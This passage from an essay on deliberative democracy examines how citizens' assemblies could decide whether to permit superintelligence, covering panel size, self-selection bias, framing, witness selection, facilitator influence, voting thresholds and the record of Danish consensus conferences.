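A consensus conference has about 15 members, and the median panel in the OECD data that Spada and Peixoto used had 40. A random panel of 15 would have a 46% chance of including none of the 5% of Americans who support unregulated AI development. A random panel of 100 would almost certainly include at least one, but a single such member could join only one table's discussion at a time.

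Quotas can guarantee places for a small group if the organisers think of that group and some of its members volunteer, but they can't do this for every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population divided into five equal groups on each of four traits (age, income, education and region) and into two by gender. An assembly would need 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 members to include just one person of each combination.

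The margin of error is only a guide for a real assembly, because it applies to people picked at random who all agree to take part. Quotas can reduce the random error somewhat if the traits they cover are related to people's opinions. Self-selection adds a different kind of error, which extra members do not reduce. A panel of 500 drawn from the imaginary volunteers above would start out about 75% worried, give or take four points, in a country where the true figure is 50%. Pollsters can partly correct a skewed sample by giving some answers more weight, but an assembly would have trouble justifying a rule that gave some members more votes than others.

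The formula also applies only to the opinions members bring with them. Members influence each other once they start talking, and a persuasive member or an unlucky mix of people at one table may change the outcome. Spada and Peixoto therefore distinguish how well a panel matches the public at the start from how well its verdict matches what the public would decide after the same process. A larger panel helps with the initial match, but they argue that organisers would need to run several independent panels and combine the results to estimate how well the verdict matches.

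### Precision or depth

The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed an early version of the mini-public, imagined about 1,000 people deliberating for perhaps a year and meeting by telecommunications. That many people would reduce the margin of error to about three percentage points. But halving the margin takes four times as many people, which cuts the time available for each person to a quarter.

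Suppose an assembly spends six hours a day in full session for 19 days, roughly the average length of a citizens' assembly. Each member could speak or ask questions for a total of 68 minutes in an assembly of 100, but less than 14 minutes in an assembly of 500. Splitting into small groups gives members more time to speak but makes it harder to combine their discussions. At eight people to a table, an assembly of 100 has 13 tables and one of 500 has 63. If each table reports back for three minutes, the larger assembly needs more than three hours to hear the reports. Deliberative polls can handle hundreds of people partly because participants don't have to write anything together.

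For a decision on superintelligence, five separate panels of 100 would probably be better than one panel of 500. Their combined estimate of initial opinion would be about as precise, and each panel would be small enough to work as an ordinary assembly. Comparing the panels would also show whether groups that discuss the same evidence separately reach the same answer. Spada and Peixoto knew of no case in which anyone had combined parallel panels drawn from one large representative sample, and they warn that results are hard to combine when each panel writes its own proposals. But every panel could answer the same question about whether to permit building superintelligence, with the same fixed options.

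Recruiting 500 members would require letters to about 136,000 households, at the climate assembly's ratio of invitations to seats. If worried people were still three times as likely to accept, all five panels would have the same bias, and their agreement could make the result look more reliable than it was.

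## Who briefs the members and how briefing shapes the answer

Parallel panels would also share whatever question and information kit the organisers gave them. Organisers could push the panels towards a particular answer without tampering with the lottery. They could word the question to suit themselves, leave out an option, pick the witnesses, edit the briefing, steer the discussion or draft the recommendations. Organisers with no preferred answer have to make decisions about the same things, and those decisions can still affect the answer.

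### The question and the missing options

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a consensus conference on environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air so that governments can weigh the costs and benefits of protecting them. The subject was already political. A new government had promised "more environment for money" and had put Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician many environmental scientists distrusted, in charge of an institute that produced such analyses.

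Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, reports that the board wanted to avoid a polarised argument about environmental economics, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses instead. The information material opened by stating that the method would become more influential. The lay panel answered "yes but", calling the method a useful tool if certain conditions were met. Blok thinks the framing was an important reason for this answer. The members were free to reject the method, and their statement was quite critical of it, but with the government already committed, a flat rejection would have looked naive.

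The French climate convention had to find fair ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030. Its governance committee divided the 150 members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) points out that this framing focused on energy demand. The convention therefore said little about supply, including the future of nuclear power.

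The members also removed an option themselves. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 respondents supported raising the carbon tax. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. Nobody raised the tax again. By the end, 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. Giraudet and colleagues, who were among 30 researchers observing the convention, treat this as evidence of the members' independence. It may also be evidence that a few forceful people can remove an option that about half the panel favoured.

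### Who counts as an expert

At the Danish conference, a planning committee suggested experts and the lay panel chose among them. Nine of the 19 who appeared were economists, seven of them specialists in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and representatives of a conservation group and the national ethics council. Nobody from the rival school of ecological economics took part, although Denmark had several ecological economists. Blok finds the omission curious, but says nobody can know whether including them would have changed the panel's mind.

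The panel separated its questions about ethics and culture from the scientific ones. Economists mostly answered the technical questions and other experts handled the ethics, which made the economists' methods look free of value judgements. The sociologist challenged this impression by attacking the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the weight of costs and benefits for each year they lie in the future. She proposed a rate of zero, so that harm to future generations would count in full. The economists then had to argue about the rate in public, and the panel could see how much they disagreed.

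Parts of her testimony reappeared almost word for word in the panel's statement. The statement also stressed the precautionary principle, which a prominent natural scientist had discussed. Blok thinks the conservation group and the ethics council were too vague to have as much effect. He concludes that the most effective critics were "hybrid" experts, who understood the technical methods and could also expose the values built into them.

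The members also judged the witnesses. According to the project coordinator, the members lost some respect for the environmental economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens "would not listen". Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer influence from the documents and the public sessions. Matching phrases show where the panel got its wording, but the sociologist may only have expressed what members already thought.

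Surveys of three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scottish towns in 2013–14, show more clearly when people change their minds. Researchers questioned the 47 jurors at the start, after a day of evidence, after a break of two or three weeks and after a day of deliberation. Opinions moved most on the evidence day, mainly against wind power, and hardly changed during the break. But the juries reacted differently to nearly the same witnesses. Support for wind power fell sharply in Helensburgh, where a developer was proposing a wind farm, and much less in Aberfeldy, which already had one. The jurors also talked to each other on the evidence day, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of the witnesses.

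The same juries show how hard it is to find a balanced set of witnesses. Each jury heard one "neutral" witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, all of them men. One came from the board overseeing the project because nobody else was available. The neutral witness spoke first and without an opponent, and both jurors and other witnesses doubted his neutrality.

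Whoever speaks first may have unusual influence. Many members of the French convention said that the opening talks by the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte had radically changed their attitude to climate change. Researchers have studied witnesses so little that it is hard to say whether a different speaking order would have changed a panel's verdict.

### The briefing text

The briefing at Britain's 2007 public events on nuclear power was slanted, despite several of the usual safeguards. The government had already said that its preliminary view was to let energy companies build new nuclear power stations. In February that year, according to Chemistry World's *Will Britain ever build another nuclear power station?*, the High Court had ruled an earlier consultation "inadequate" and "misleading". The government then hired a research company, Opinion Leader, to run deliberative events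 in nine places on the same day in September. The Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the research industry's code of conduct, investigated after Greenpeace complained about the handouts, slides and videos.

A citizens' advisory board met three times to look at the materials, and 30 members of the public tried them out. Environmental groups, the nuclear industry, trade unions and others commented on two sets of drafts. But government officials read the second set of comments, decided how to respond and prepared the final text. Opinion Leader approved their changes without seeing all the comments. The outside groups never saw the final drafts, and Opinion Leader did not review the finished materials as a whole or record who changed what and why.

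The board found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information, which created a "material risk" of leading participants towards a particular answer. According to The Independent, some material showed nuclear and renewable power in green, and coal, oil and gas in blue. Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) reported that Opinion Leader rejected the finding and said the industry body was "not competent to assess" such new techniques.

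The board examined the company's procedures and did not test whether the slant had changed anyone's mind. It ruled 13 months after the events, and the government stood by the result, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*.

### Facilitators and drafters

Facilitators are supposed to be neutral, but an experiment in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) suggests how much they could sway a panel if they weren't. The 107 students on a political science course discussed the course requirements in groups of about five, then took a binding vote. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a neutral moderator and others a moderator who argued for one option. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

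In the neutral groups, 17% voted to write a short paper and a long final one instead of three short ones. Where the moderator argued for the long paper, support for it was about 20 points higher. Moderators who argued for an unpopular type of exam had a similar effect. These moderators both endorsed an option and argued for it, so the experiment can't show whether the endorsement or the argument persuaded people.

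Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the choice of moderator explained more than a third of the variation in groups' answers. A trained facilitator who tries to be neutral should have much less influence. But an effect a quarter as large as the one in the student experiment would be enough to reverse a 52–48 vote on superintelligence. AI facilitators built by the company seeking permission would not remove the problem.

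Professionals can also shape the answer when they help draft it. The French president had promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter" if the members wrote them in a ready-to-use form, so the convention had 19 technical advisers and six legal ones. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers rewrote them. The members then started the next session from the reworked text.

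Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push for some measures and dismiss others, and the facilitators didn't always step in. One of the governance committee's chairs spoke as an expert. One of the three guarantors, whose job was to protect the convention's impartiality, gave members a personal opinion on some measures. Members learned the voting rules only a few hours before the final votes. They had to accept or reject measures in blocks of up to 13, and they approved 43 of the 44 blocks. Giraudet and colleagues think the grouping contributed to the high approval.

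They nevertheless conclude that the members kept their freedom of choice and were fully responsible for the result. Some proposals, such as those on buildings, strongly reflected the experts' views, but others, such as lower speed limits, were far from what most experts had suggested. Members also refused to send most of their proposals to a referendum, although leading organisers had encouraged them to. In a survey at the end, members said the professionals had mostly refined their ideas and seldom supplied new ones. But only 63 people answered that question, and they may have been the more satisfied members.

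The conclusion is convincing for proposals that members discussed and fought over. It is less convincing for subjects that never reached them, such as nuclear power, because people can't easily resist an omission they haven't noticed. In a decision on superintelligence, conditions would need to be drafted with particular care. If members asked for proof of safety and a lawyer changed this to "reasonable assurance", the developer would have a much easier test to pass.

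### How well the safeguards work

Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of choosing witnesses by how much control the members have, from the worst, where the body that commissioned the panel recommends witnesses, to the best, where members identify their own. South Australia came fairly close to the best in 2016, when it held two juries on expanding its nuclear industry. The first jury picked its witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second, with about 350 members, had a list of 200. Jurors had suggested 40 of them, and a group of interested organisations had suggested the rest.

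But members who are new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick people they already agree with. A jury on infrastructure in Melbourne dealt with this by having an oversight panel choose the first day's witnesses and letting the jurors choose the later ones. This seems sensible if organisers must follow up the members' requests, since the French organisers ignored several from their members.

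An advisory board with members from opposing sides can catch an unfair claim before a panel sees it. But both sides may overlook a third position. Every wind farm witness Roberts and colleagues interviewed had doubts about the for-and-against format. The choice of board is also open to manipulation. In *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, Roberts (2022) found no detailed, transparent account of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee them.

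Checking testimony in advance depends on the witnesses' cooperation. The Scottish organisers asked for slides before the event and received none. Roberts and colleagues suggest that publishing the testimony might encourage witnesses to bring better evidence, but they do not test this. Outside evaluators can find faults, as they did in France and Britain, but an evaluation published after the vote can't correct it. Evaluators would be more useful if they could postpone a session until the organisers had fixed a misleading text. In light of the British ruling, organisers could also take simple precautions, such as recording every change to the briefing and having someone independent of the client approve the final version.

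There is little evidence that any of these safeguards improves a verdict, partly because organisers have run so few experiments. The parallel panels proposed earlier could provide some if organisers varied the order of witnesses and moved facilitators between panels. This would reveal only large effects, because two panels of 100 drawn from an evenly divided public can differ by about 14 percentage points by chance.

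### Briefing a panel on superintelligence

Experts disagree so widely about the danger of superintelligence that the choice of witnesses could decide the outcome. Hearing equal numbers of optimists and pessimists would give members the impression that experts are evenly divided, which may be false. To match the balance of expert opinion, organisers would have to decide who is an expert. If they counted only people who had built the most advanced AI systems, most of the witnesses would be current or former employees of a few companies. Former employees might make good witnesses, since they know the technology and are freer than current ones to question the companies' assumptions.

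If specialists can't determine whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%, a lay panel can't either, but it can decide how large a chance would be acceptable and what to do while the specialists disagree. The Danish panel did something similar when it listed the economists' disagreements as a reason for caution. Organisers would have to avoid treating "is it safe?" as a purely technical question, because any definition of "safe" includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

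The companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Like the British officials in 2007, they know the most and have a preferred answer. The Market Research Standards Board accepted that the officials were best placed to deal with technical comments, but it still expected Opinion Leader to check their statements against easily accessible sources. There may be no such source for a company's internal safety tests. An assembly normally has no power to demand documents, so a company could present its reassuring results and withhold the others. A parliament could give the assembly that power, or appoint inspectors with full access. Otherwise the assembly should probably ignore any safety claim that no outsider has been able to check.

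Some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as the details of how a model could help someone make a weapon. Members could hear it in private, but then the public couldn't check what had persuaded them, and the deliberations would no longer meet Ballange's condition of being open throughout. Security vetting would also remove some of the people the lottery had picked. Or inspectors could read the material and tell members only their conclusions, which members would have to take on trust. Secrecy is a smaller problem if members refuse, because they can say no when they haven't seen enough to be confident. If they approve on the basis of hidden evidence, everyone else has to trust members who were themselves trusting others.

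### Three ways to put the question

The question "Should superintelligence be built?" makes refusal as easy to choose as approval, but small changes in its wording would greatly affect the result. If a panel started with the same views as the Americans in the poll described earlier, 64% would presumably say no to building it now, but only 30% would say that nobody should ever build it. The other 34% want proof of safety first, and a yes-or-no question leaves them to guess whether the organisers mean now or ever.

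A panel that was asked "under what conditions?" would produce more useful detail, and its witnesses would probably be engineers and regulators discussing tests and inspections. But the wording implies that some conditions would be good enough. Members who opposed superintelligence altogether would have to work on improving a plan they rejected, and the panel would probably return another "yes, but". Organisers could reduce this bias by listing "under no conditions" as an answer and calling witnesses to defend it.

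A panel asked "Who should decide?" would hear from lawyers and political scientists, and people who disagree about superintelligence might still agree on an answer. Asking this could help settle where a panel's authority comes from but would reveal little about whether the public wants the technology. The members might also be biased towards assemblies. At the end of the French convention, its members rated assemblies' potential to improve democratic life at an average of 7.6 out of 10.

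If the purpose is to find out whether the public agrees to superintelligence, the panel should first choose between "never", "not until certain conditions are met" and "now", and work on the conditions only if the second option wins. If the panel started with the conditions, members would spend months designing safeguards before anyone asked them whether to go ahead, and many would be reluctant to throw that work away.

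## How discussion becomes a verdict

After the witnesses leave, an assembly's members talk to each other, which may change their minds again. The organisers' decision rule then turns their opinions into an answer, and different rules can produce different answers from the same opinions. A small panel can also give the wrong answer by chance.

### What happens when people talk

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 people who answered essentially the same questions but saw no briefing and joined no discussion.

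Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of them, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend the parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of the 26, while the control group had hardly moved. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

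Some of the changes went beyond compromise between the two parties. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers. Support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. The bond result shows that discussion can bring opposing parties closer together while moving both a long way in the same direction.

An experiment in Colorado had a more worrying result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder met separately from groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, an effect known as group polarization. One explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear many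 new arguments for their own side and few against it. Another is that they adjust their views to win the others' approval.

Dallas and Colorado obviously differed in whether they mixed people with opposing views, but two experiments in Finland suggest that other differences mattered too. In 2012, researchers in the Turku region sorted volunteers by their views on immigration. They put some into like-minded groups and others into groups of eight with four people from each side. All 207 participants saw the same factual briefing, and every group had a trained moderator and rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions.

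On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores meant more favourable views of immigration, opponents in the mixed groups moved up by 1.8 points. Opponents who talked only to each other moved up by 0.7 points, little more than the 0.5 points for opponents in the control group, who didn't attend anything. But the like-minded discussions clearly didn't make opponents more hostile.

Supporters of immigration did not move towards the opponents in either kind of group. Perhaps the arguments for immigration were better, or perhaps people on a university campus were reluctant to express an unpopular view, even in an anonymous survey. It is hard to predict which view of superintelligence people would be embarrassed to hold.

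The other Finnish experiment tested the rules themselves. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), researchers sorted people into like-minded groups by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned some of the groups to follow deliberative rules. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme.

A move towards an extreme is not always a sign of bad deliberation, though. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that the people who became more extreme in a Finnish experiment on immigration were much like those who became more moderate, both in social background and in how they thought and felt. If a panel moved from "not until it is safe" to "never" after hearing about superintelligence, the direction of the change would not show whether the panel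 had learned something or been swept along by its own enthusiasm.

### Which features of the design matter

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on how often discussion distorts opinion. It covers 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 cases, each case being one small group's change of opinion on one issue. The group became more extreme in 45% of cases. Its members' opinions became more alike in 60%, but usually only slightly. Groups did not generally move towards the views that men or better-educated members had started with. Participants changed their opinions by an average of about a fifth of the scale, but not in a consistent direction.

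Luskin and colleagues attribute this to the design. Participants don't have to agree on a joint text, so they don't need to win anyone over or give way. Their questionnaires are confidential, and moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer. Organisers also select participants at random and assign them to groups at random, so most groups contain a range of views.

This explanation is plausible but largely untested. All 21 events were deliberative polls, so the data can't show what would have happened under another format. Luskin and colleagues, who include James Fishkin, the inventor of deliberative polling, acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence about individual features.

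If they are right, a citizens' assembly on superintelligence would be more exposed to social pressure than a deliberative poll, because its members, though randomly drawn, would have to reach a decision together. Organisers could recover some of the poll's protection by giving members confidential questionnaires at each stage and banning a show of hands before the final vote. The questionnaires would also show when opinion changed, which would help outsiders judge whether a witness, a briefing or the discussion was responsible.

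### What consensus hides and a count reveals

A consensus conference ends with a text that every member is supposed to accept. Suppose 70% of the public would approve superintelligence after deliberating. If 15 randomly chosen people decided independently, the chance that all of them would approve is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. Even with 95% public support, the chance would be 46%. A unanimous yes from a real panel would therefore mean either that almost everyone in the country would agree or that the discussion had moved the members toward agreement. Readers of the text couldn't tell whether the doubters had been persuaded, worn down or satisfied by a vague phrase.

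Vague phrases are a particular danger because they can hide disagreement about whether to go ahead. One member might think that superintelligence could be safe within two years, and another that it could never be safe, yet both could sign a statement that developers "may proceed once safety has been demonstrated".

Agreement may also be temporary. In an experiment in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people decided how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while others used the median, the middle value when members' choices are put in order. Discussion led people towards a fairer division under both rules, but the effect disappeared once they went back to deciding alone.

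The evidence from Dallas is mixed. Fishkin and colleagues note that some of the changes faded, although more than a year later participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching guide to the event, assumes that participants eventually returned to their old views. Before an irreversible approval, it would be sensible to ask members again a few months after they had gone home.

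A vote count at least shows how many members disagreed, and in most published counts few did. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) examines the recommendations of 11 climate assemblies in Europe. Approval averaged 93% across the 306 recommendations with available figures, and three-quarters of the recommendations had more than 90%.

These figures cover much less than mini-publics in general, though Kyi and colleagues cite them as evidence that such bodies reach high agreement. Lage and colleagues looked only at climate policies that would reduce consumption, such as a tax on frequent flyers. They dropped proposals with less than 50% support, and they counted recommendations from Austria and Luxembourg as having full or nearly full approval because those assemblies worked by consensus.

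The high figures are also partly a result of how assemblies work, because members can rewrite a proposal until most of them like it, or drop it before the final vote. The 93% is therefore evidence that people can agree on a list they helped to write. It is a poor guide to how divided they would be over whether to permit superintelligence, because they could change that question much less.

### Choosing a voting rule

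A simple majority treats both sides equally and nearly always produces an answer. But it gives 51 votes out of 100 the same effect as 95, and one member changing their mind can reverse the result. A supermajority rule, such as two-thirds, puts the burden of persuasion on one side. If approving superintelligence required 67 votes out of 100, any 34 members could block it. That fits the earlier argument that a temporary refusal needs less authority than an approval, but only if the rule specifies what happens when neither side gets 67 votes. If development could then go ahead, the supermajority requirement would favor the developers.

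Members who vote by secret ballot can reject what their table seemed to agree on without facing anyone. Secrecy would also hinder the kind of corruption that worries Landa and Pevnick, since a company couldn't tell whom to reward. However, it can't reverse a change of mind that happened before the vote. Schkade and colleagues reported in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike after discussion. A secret ballot also makes it harder for the public to ask members for their reasons. An assembly could partly make up for this by publishing each side's main arguments with the vote count.

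The questionnaires in a deliberative poll can show how strongly people feel and how many changed their minds, which a yes-or-no ballot can't. But participants may answer more carelessly if they know their answers won't decide anything.

A choice between "never", "not until certain conditions are met" and "now" needs a further rule, because all three options may fall short of a majority. Suppose the votes split 35, 30 and 35. The middle option comes last, yet it would beat either of the others head to head if the voters at each end preferred it to the opposite end. Counting only first choices would discard the option most members would accept. Organisers could instead ask members to rank the three options, then use the rankings to compare each pair.

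### How often a panel would get the majority wrong

Suppose that 45% of the public would favour building superintelligence after deliberating, so the considered answer is no. A panel drawn by simple random sampling may still say yes, because it happens to contain too many supporters. If s is the share of the public in favour, n is the number of members and m is the number of votes needed, the chance of approval is

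Σ C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With s = 0.45, a simple majority means 8 votes out of 15, 51 out of 100 or 251 out of 500. A tie counts as a refusal.

| Members | Majority approves when 45% of the public would | Two-thirds approve when 45% of the public would | Two-thirds not reached when 70% of the public would approve |
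|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35% | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.001% | 22% |
| 500 | 1% | Almost 0% | 5% |

Under majority rule, a panel the size of a consensus conference would wrongly approve about one time in three. An assembly of 100 would do so about one time in eight, which is still a high risk for a decision that might be irreversible. A two-thirds rule almost eliminates this error at 100 members, but the assembly would then refuse 22% of the time even if 70% of the public would approve.

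A two-thirds threshold is stricter than necessary if its only purpose is to guard against an unlucky draw of members. If a 100-member panel needed 58 votes to approve, it would wrongly approve less than 1% of the time when public support was 45%, and wrongly refuse less than 1% of the time when support was 70%. But some people may read "strong public buy-in" as requiring two-thirds of the public itself to agree. Even 67 votes would be slightly too few for that, because the panel would still have a 9% chance of reaching 67 if only 60% of the public were in support. A government would have to decide whether its threshold was meant to establish a level of public support or only to protect against an unlucky draw.

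These figures are optimistic because they assume that the members are a true random sample. A supermajority rule protects much less well against a biased pool of volunteers than against bad luck in the draw. If supporters were twice as likely as opponents to volunteer, the pool would be 62% in favour even though only 45% of the public was. An assembly of 100 drawn from that pool would have an 18% chance of reaching two-thirds, compared with about one in 100,000 with a true random sample. If supporters were three times as likely to volunteer, the chance would be about 84%.

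The formula also assumes that members vote independently, although they have spent months talking to each other. If discussion at tables of eight gave tablemates' votes a correlation of 0.1, an assembly of 100 would be about as reliable as 59 independent voters, and its chance of wrongly approving by simple majority would rise from 13% to about 20%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far, the right answer has meant whatever the public would choose after deliberating. Some supporters of assemblies make the stronger claim that a large group is likely to find the true answer. The classic argument for this is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of an odd number of voters independently has the same chance p of choosing it. If p is above one half but below 1, a majority of three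 or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

The arithmetic is the same as in the table, with each member's chance of being right in place of the public's level of support. If each member is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 15, 84% in a group of 101 and 99% in a group of 501. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each member is right less than half the time. If each member is right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 16% of the time.

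The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether a system would escape human control is such a question, even if nobody knows the answer yet, but whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable may not be. Even on the question of control, members might do no better than a coin toss when specialists disagree so widely. A good briefing might make members more likely to be right, but it would also make their errors more alike, because they would all have heard the same witnesses.

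Suppose there is a 20% chance that the briefing is misleading in a way that nobody notices. Each member has a 60% chance of being right with a sound briefing and a 40% chance with a misleading one, which averages to 56%. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 members would be right about 89% of the time, and a large enough assembly would almost never be wrong. But they all receive the same briefing, so the true figure for 101 members is about 79%, and adding more members could not raise it above 80%.

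Discussion can likewise raise p, if a member spots a mistake and tells the others, or spread a mistake that one member makes persuasively. A near-unanimous vote would be weak evidence of a correct verdict in the second case, since people who share an error will agree with each other. Giving separate panels different witnesses would make shared errors less likely, but not if every witness relied on the same company's safety tests. In the example above, halving the chance of a misleading briefing would raise the ceiling from 80% to 90%, which enlarging the assembly could not do.

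## Danish consensus conferences and the Danish parliament

Between 1987 and 2011, the Danish Board of Technology held more than 20 consensus conferences and sent the results to the Danish parliament. Parliament was free to ignore them, so even a reliable verdict needed legislators willing to act on it.

### From doctors to citizens

The consensus conference began as a way for doctors to assess medical treatments. In 1976 rising health care costs alarmed the US Congress, and the National Institutes of Health responded with "consensus development conferences" on technologies such as magnetic resonance imaging. Only experts took part, according to *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, an article from the development research institute IIED.

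The Danish Medical Research Council copied the idea in 1983 but separated the people who gave evidence from the people who judged it. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes the process. On the first day, a group of experts, mostly doctors, presented about 15 papers. The next morning, a panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives questioned them in public. The panel wrote its statement that night and presented it the following morning, when the experts could correct its facts but not its conclusions.

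The separation affected the outcome of the first conference, which was about the early detection of breast cancer. The experts supported general mammography screening, but the panel found no evidence that it was effective and declined to recommend it. Denmark still had no general screening when Jorgensen wrote several years later, although Sweden did. Jorgensen believed the conferences had influenced health policy somewhat, but nobody had formally evaluated them.

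Parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986, during a public controversy over biotechnology and computing. The board kept the hearing and the overnight drafting but filled the panel with ordinary citizens. It added two preparatory weekends because the citizens were new to the subject.

The board usually chose the subject itself. It collected well over 100 suggestions a year from politicians, organisations and the public, and its governors picked six or seven for projects of various kinds. For a consensus conference, it then appointed a committee of experts and interested parties with opposing views to check the background material and oversee recruitment. The board recruited some panels through newspaper advertisements, but Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) records a stratified random sample for a panel in 1999. Either way, members had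 to be willing to give up three weekends, for which they received a stipend.

The weekends were about a month apart. According to *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry, members used the first weekend to read and raise any concerns they had, and the second to turn those concerns into questions for the experts. At the third, the panel attended the public hearing and drafted its report, which it then delivered to parliament and the press. Participedia reports that a panel on infertility met at the parliament in 1993.

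### Whether the panels changed policy

The board held its first conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and excluded animals from the 1987–90 national research programme on gene technology (Levidow, 2007, *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*).

Parliament was already inclined to restrict gene technology. In 1986 it had passed a law against releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment, except in special cases. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* noted that no other country had put such a ban into an act of parliament. Levidow attributes the law to a "green" majority responding to public concern after environmental groups had campaigned. The panel may well have persuaded this majority to restrict animal research as well, but a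 panel would have been much less likely to persuade a parliament that was enthusiastic about gene technology.

Parliament's decision was also much narrower than a ban. It withheld public money from one kind of research for a few years, which would not by itself have stopped a company from paying for the same research. Denmark relaxed the 1986 restrictions only five years later, in 1991, in response to a European directive (Toft 1996, *Denmark*).

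Levidow thinks the conference mattered more through the public debate that followed. The board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology between 1987 and 1990, often with speakers from environmental groups. Danish regulators came under pressure to consider how modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming more broadly, effects that the dominant countries in the European approval process largely ignored. But parliament had also paid for a separate information campaign on biotechnology, so it is hard to say how much of this pressure came from the conference.

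In 1989 a panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and microbes in food. Parliament adopted a policy against it, except for dry spices, and kept to that policy. The timing suggests that the panel had some influence, but a parliament that had just restricted gene technology might have been wary of irradiated food anyway. The best clue would be where the exception for spices came from. If nobody had suggested it before the panel did, parliament probably got it from the panel. If officials or food companies had already proposed it, the panel may only have endorsed an existing compromise.

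Another conference found strong opposition to compulsory blood tests for job applicants, and parliament banned such tests in 1992. Heierbacher's case study, *The Danish Board of Technology*, attributes the ban only "partly" to the conference. The study drew on an interview with one of the board's project managers.

The conference on gene therapy in September 1995 came closest to a decision about authorization. Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. The first tests on humans had taken place in 1990, and the board expected more than 100 in 1995. Eleven lay people met for four days in a Copenhagen theatre to consider, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment. They could not grant permission themselves. The board described their work as a contribution to public debate and to parliament's upcoming decisions in its introduction to their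 report, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995).

This conference is also the hardest to connect with a particular decision. Participedia's entry on it lists no effects on policy. Parliament had already been planning to deal with gene therapy, so even if it had done exactly what the panel wanted, that would not have shown that the panel influenced it. The panel was also very small for such a question. Even a random panel of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including nobody from a group that made up 5% of the population.

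Accounts of the Danish model concentrate on the few conferences, out of more than 20, that parliament seemed to follow. Some agreement between the panels and parliament would have occurred by chance. If each had independently opposed half of the technologies, they would still have agreed about half the time.

Outside Denmark, people have often assumed that the panels had more influence than this. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that their findings entered parliamentary discussion "as a matter of routine" and had directly influenced decisions. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, quoted Giddens but found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into policy. They valued the conferences mainly as an expression of a Danish ideal, in which ordinary people discuss the common good without deferring to experts.

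### What members of parliament thought

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) draws on a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament and in-depth interviews with some of them. It also reports a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences.

Heierbacher gives figures from an unnamed European study that was probably this one. In it, three-quarters of the legislators knew what consensus conferences were, and roughly half of that group had been to one. But only 13% of those who knew the format (about 10% of all the members in the study) thought it sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws.

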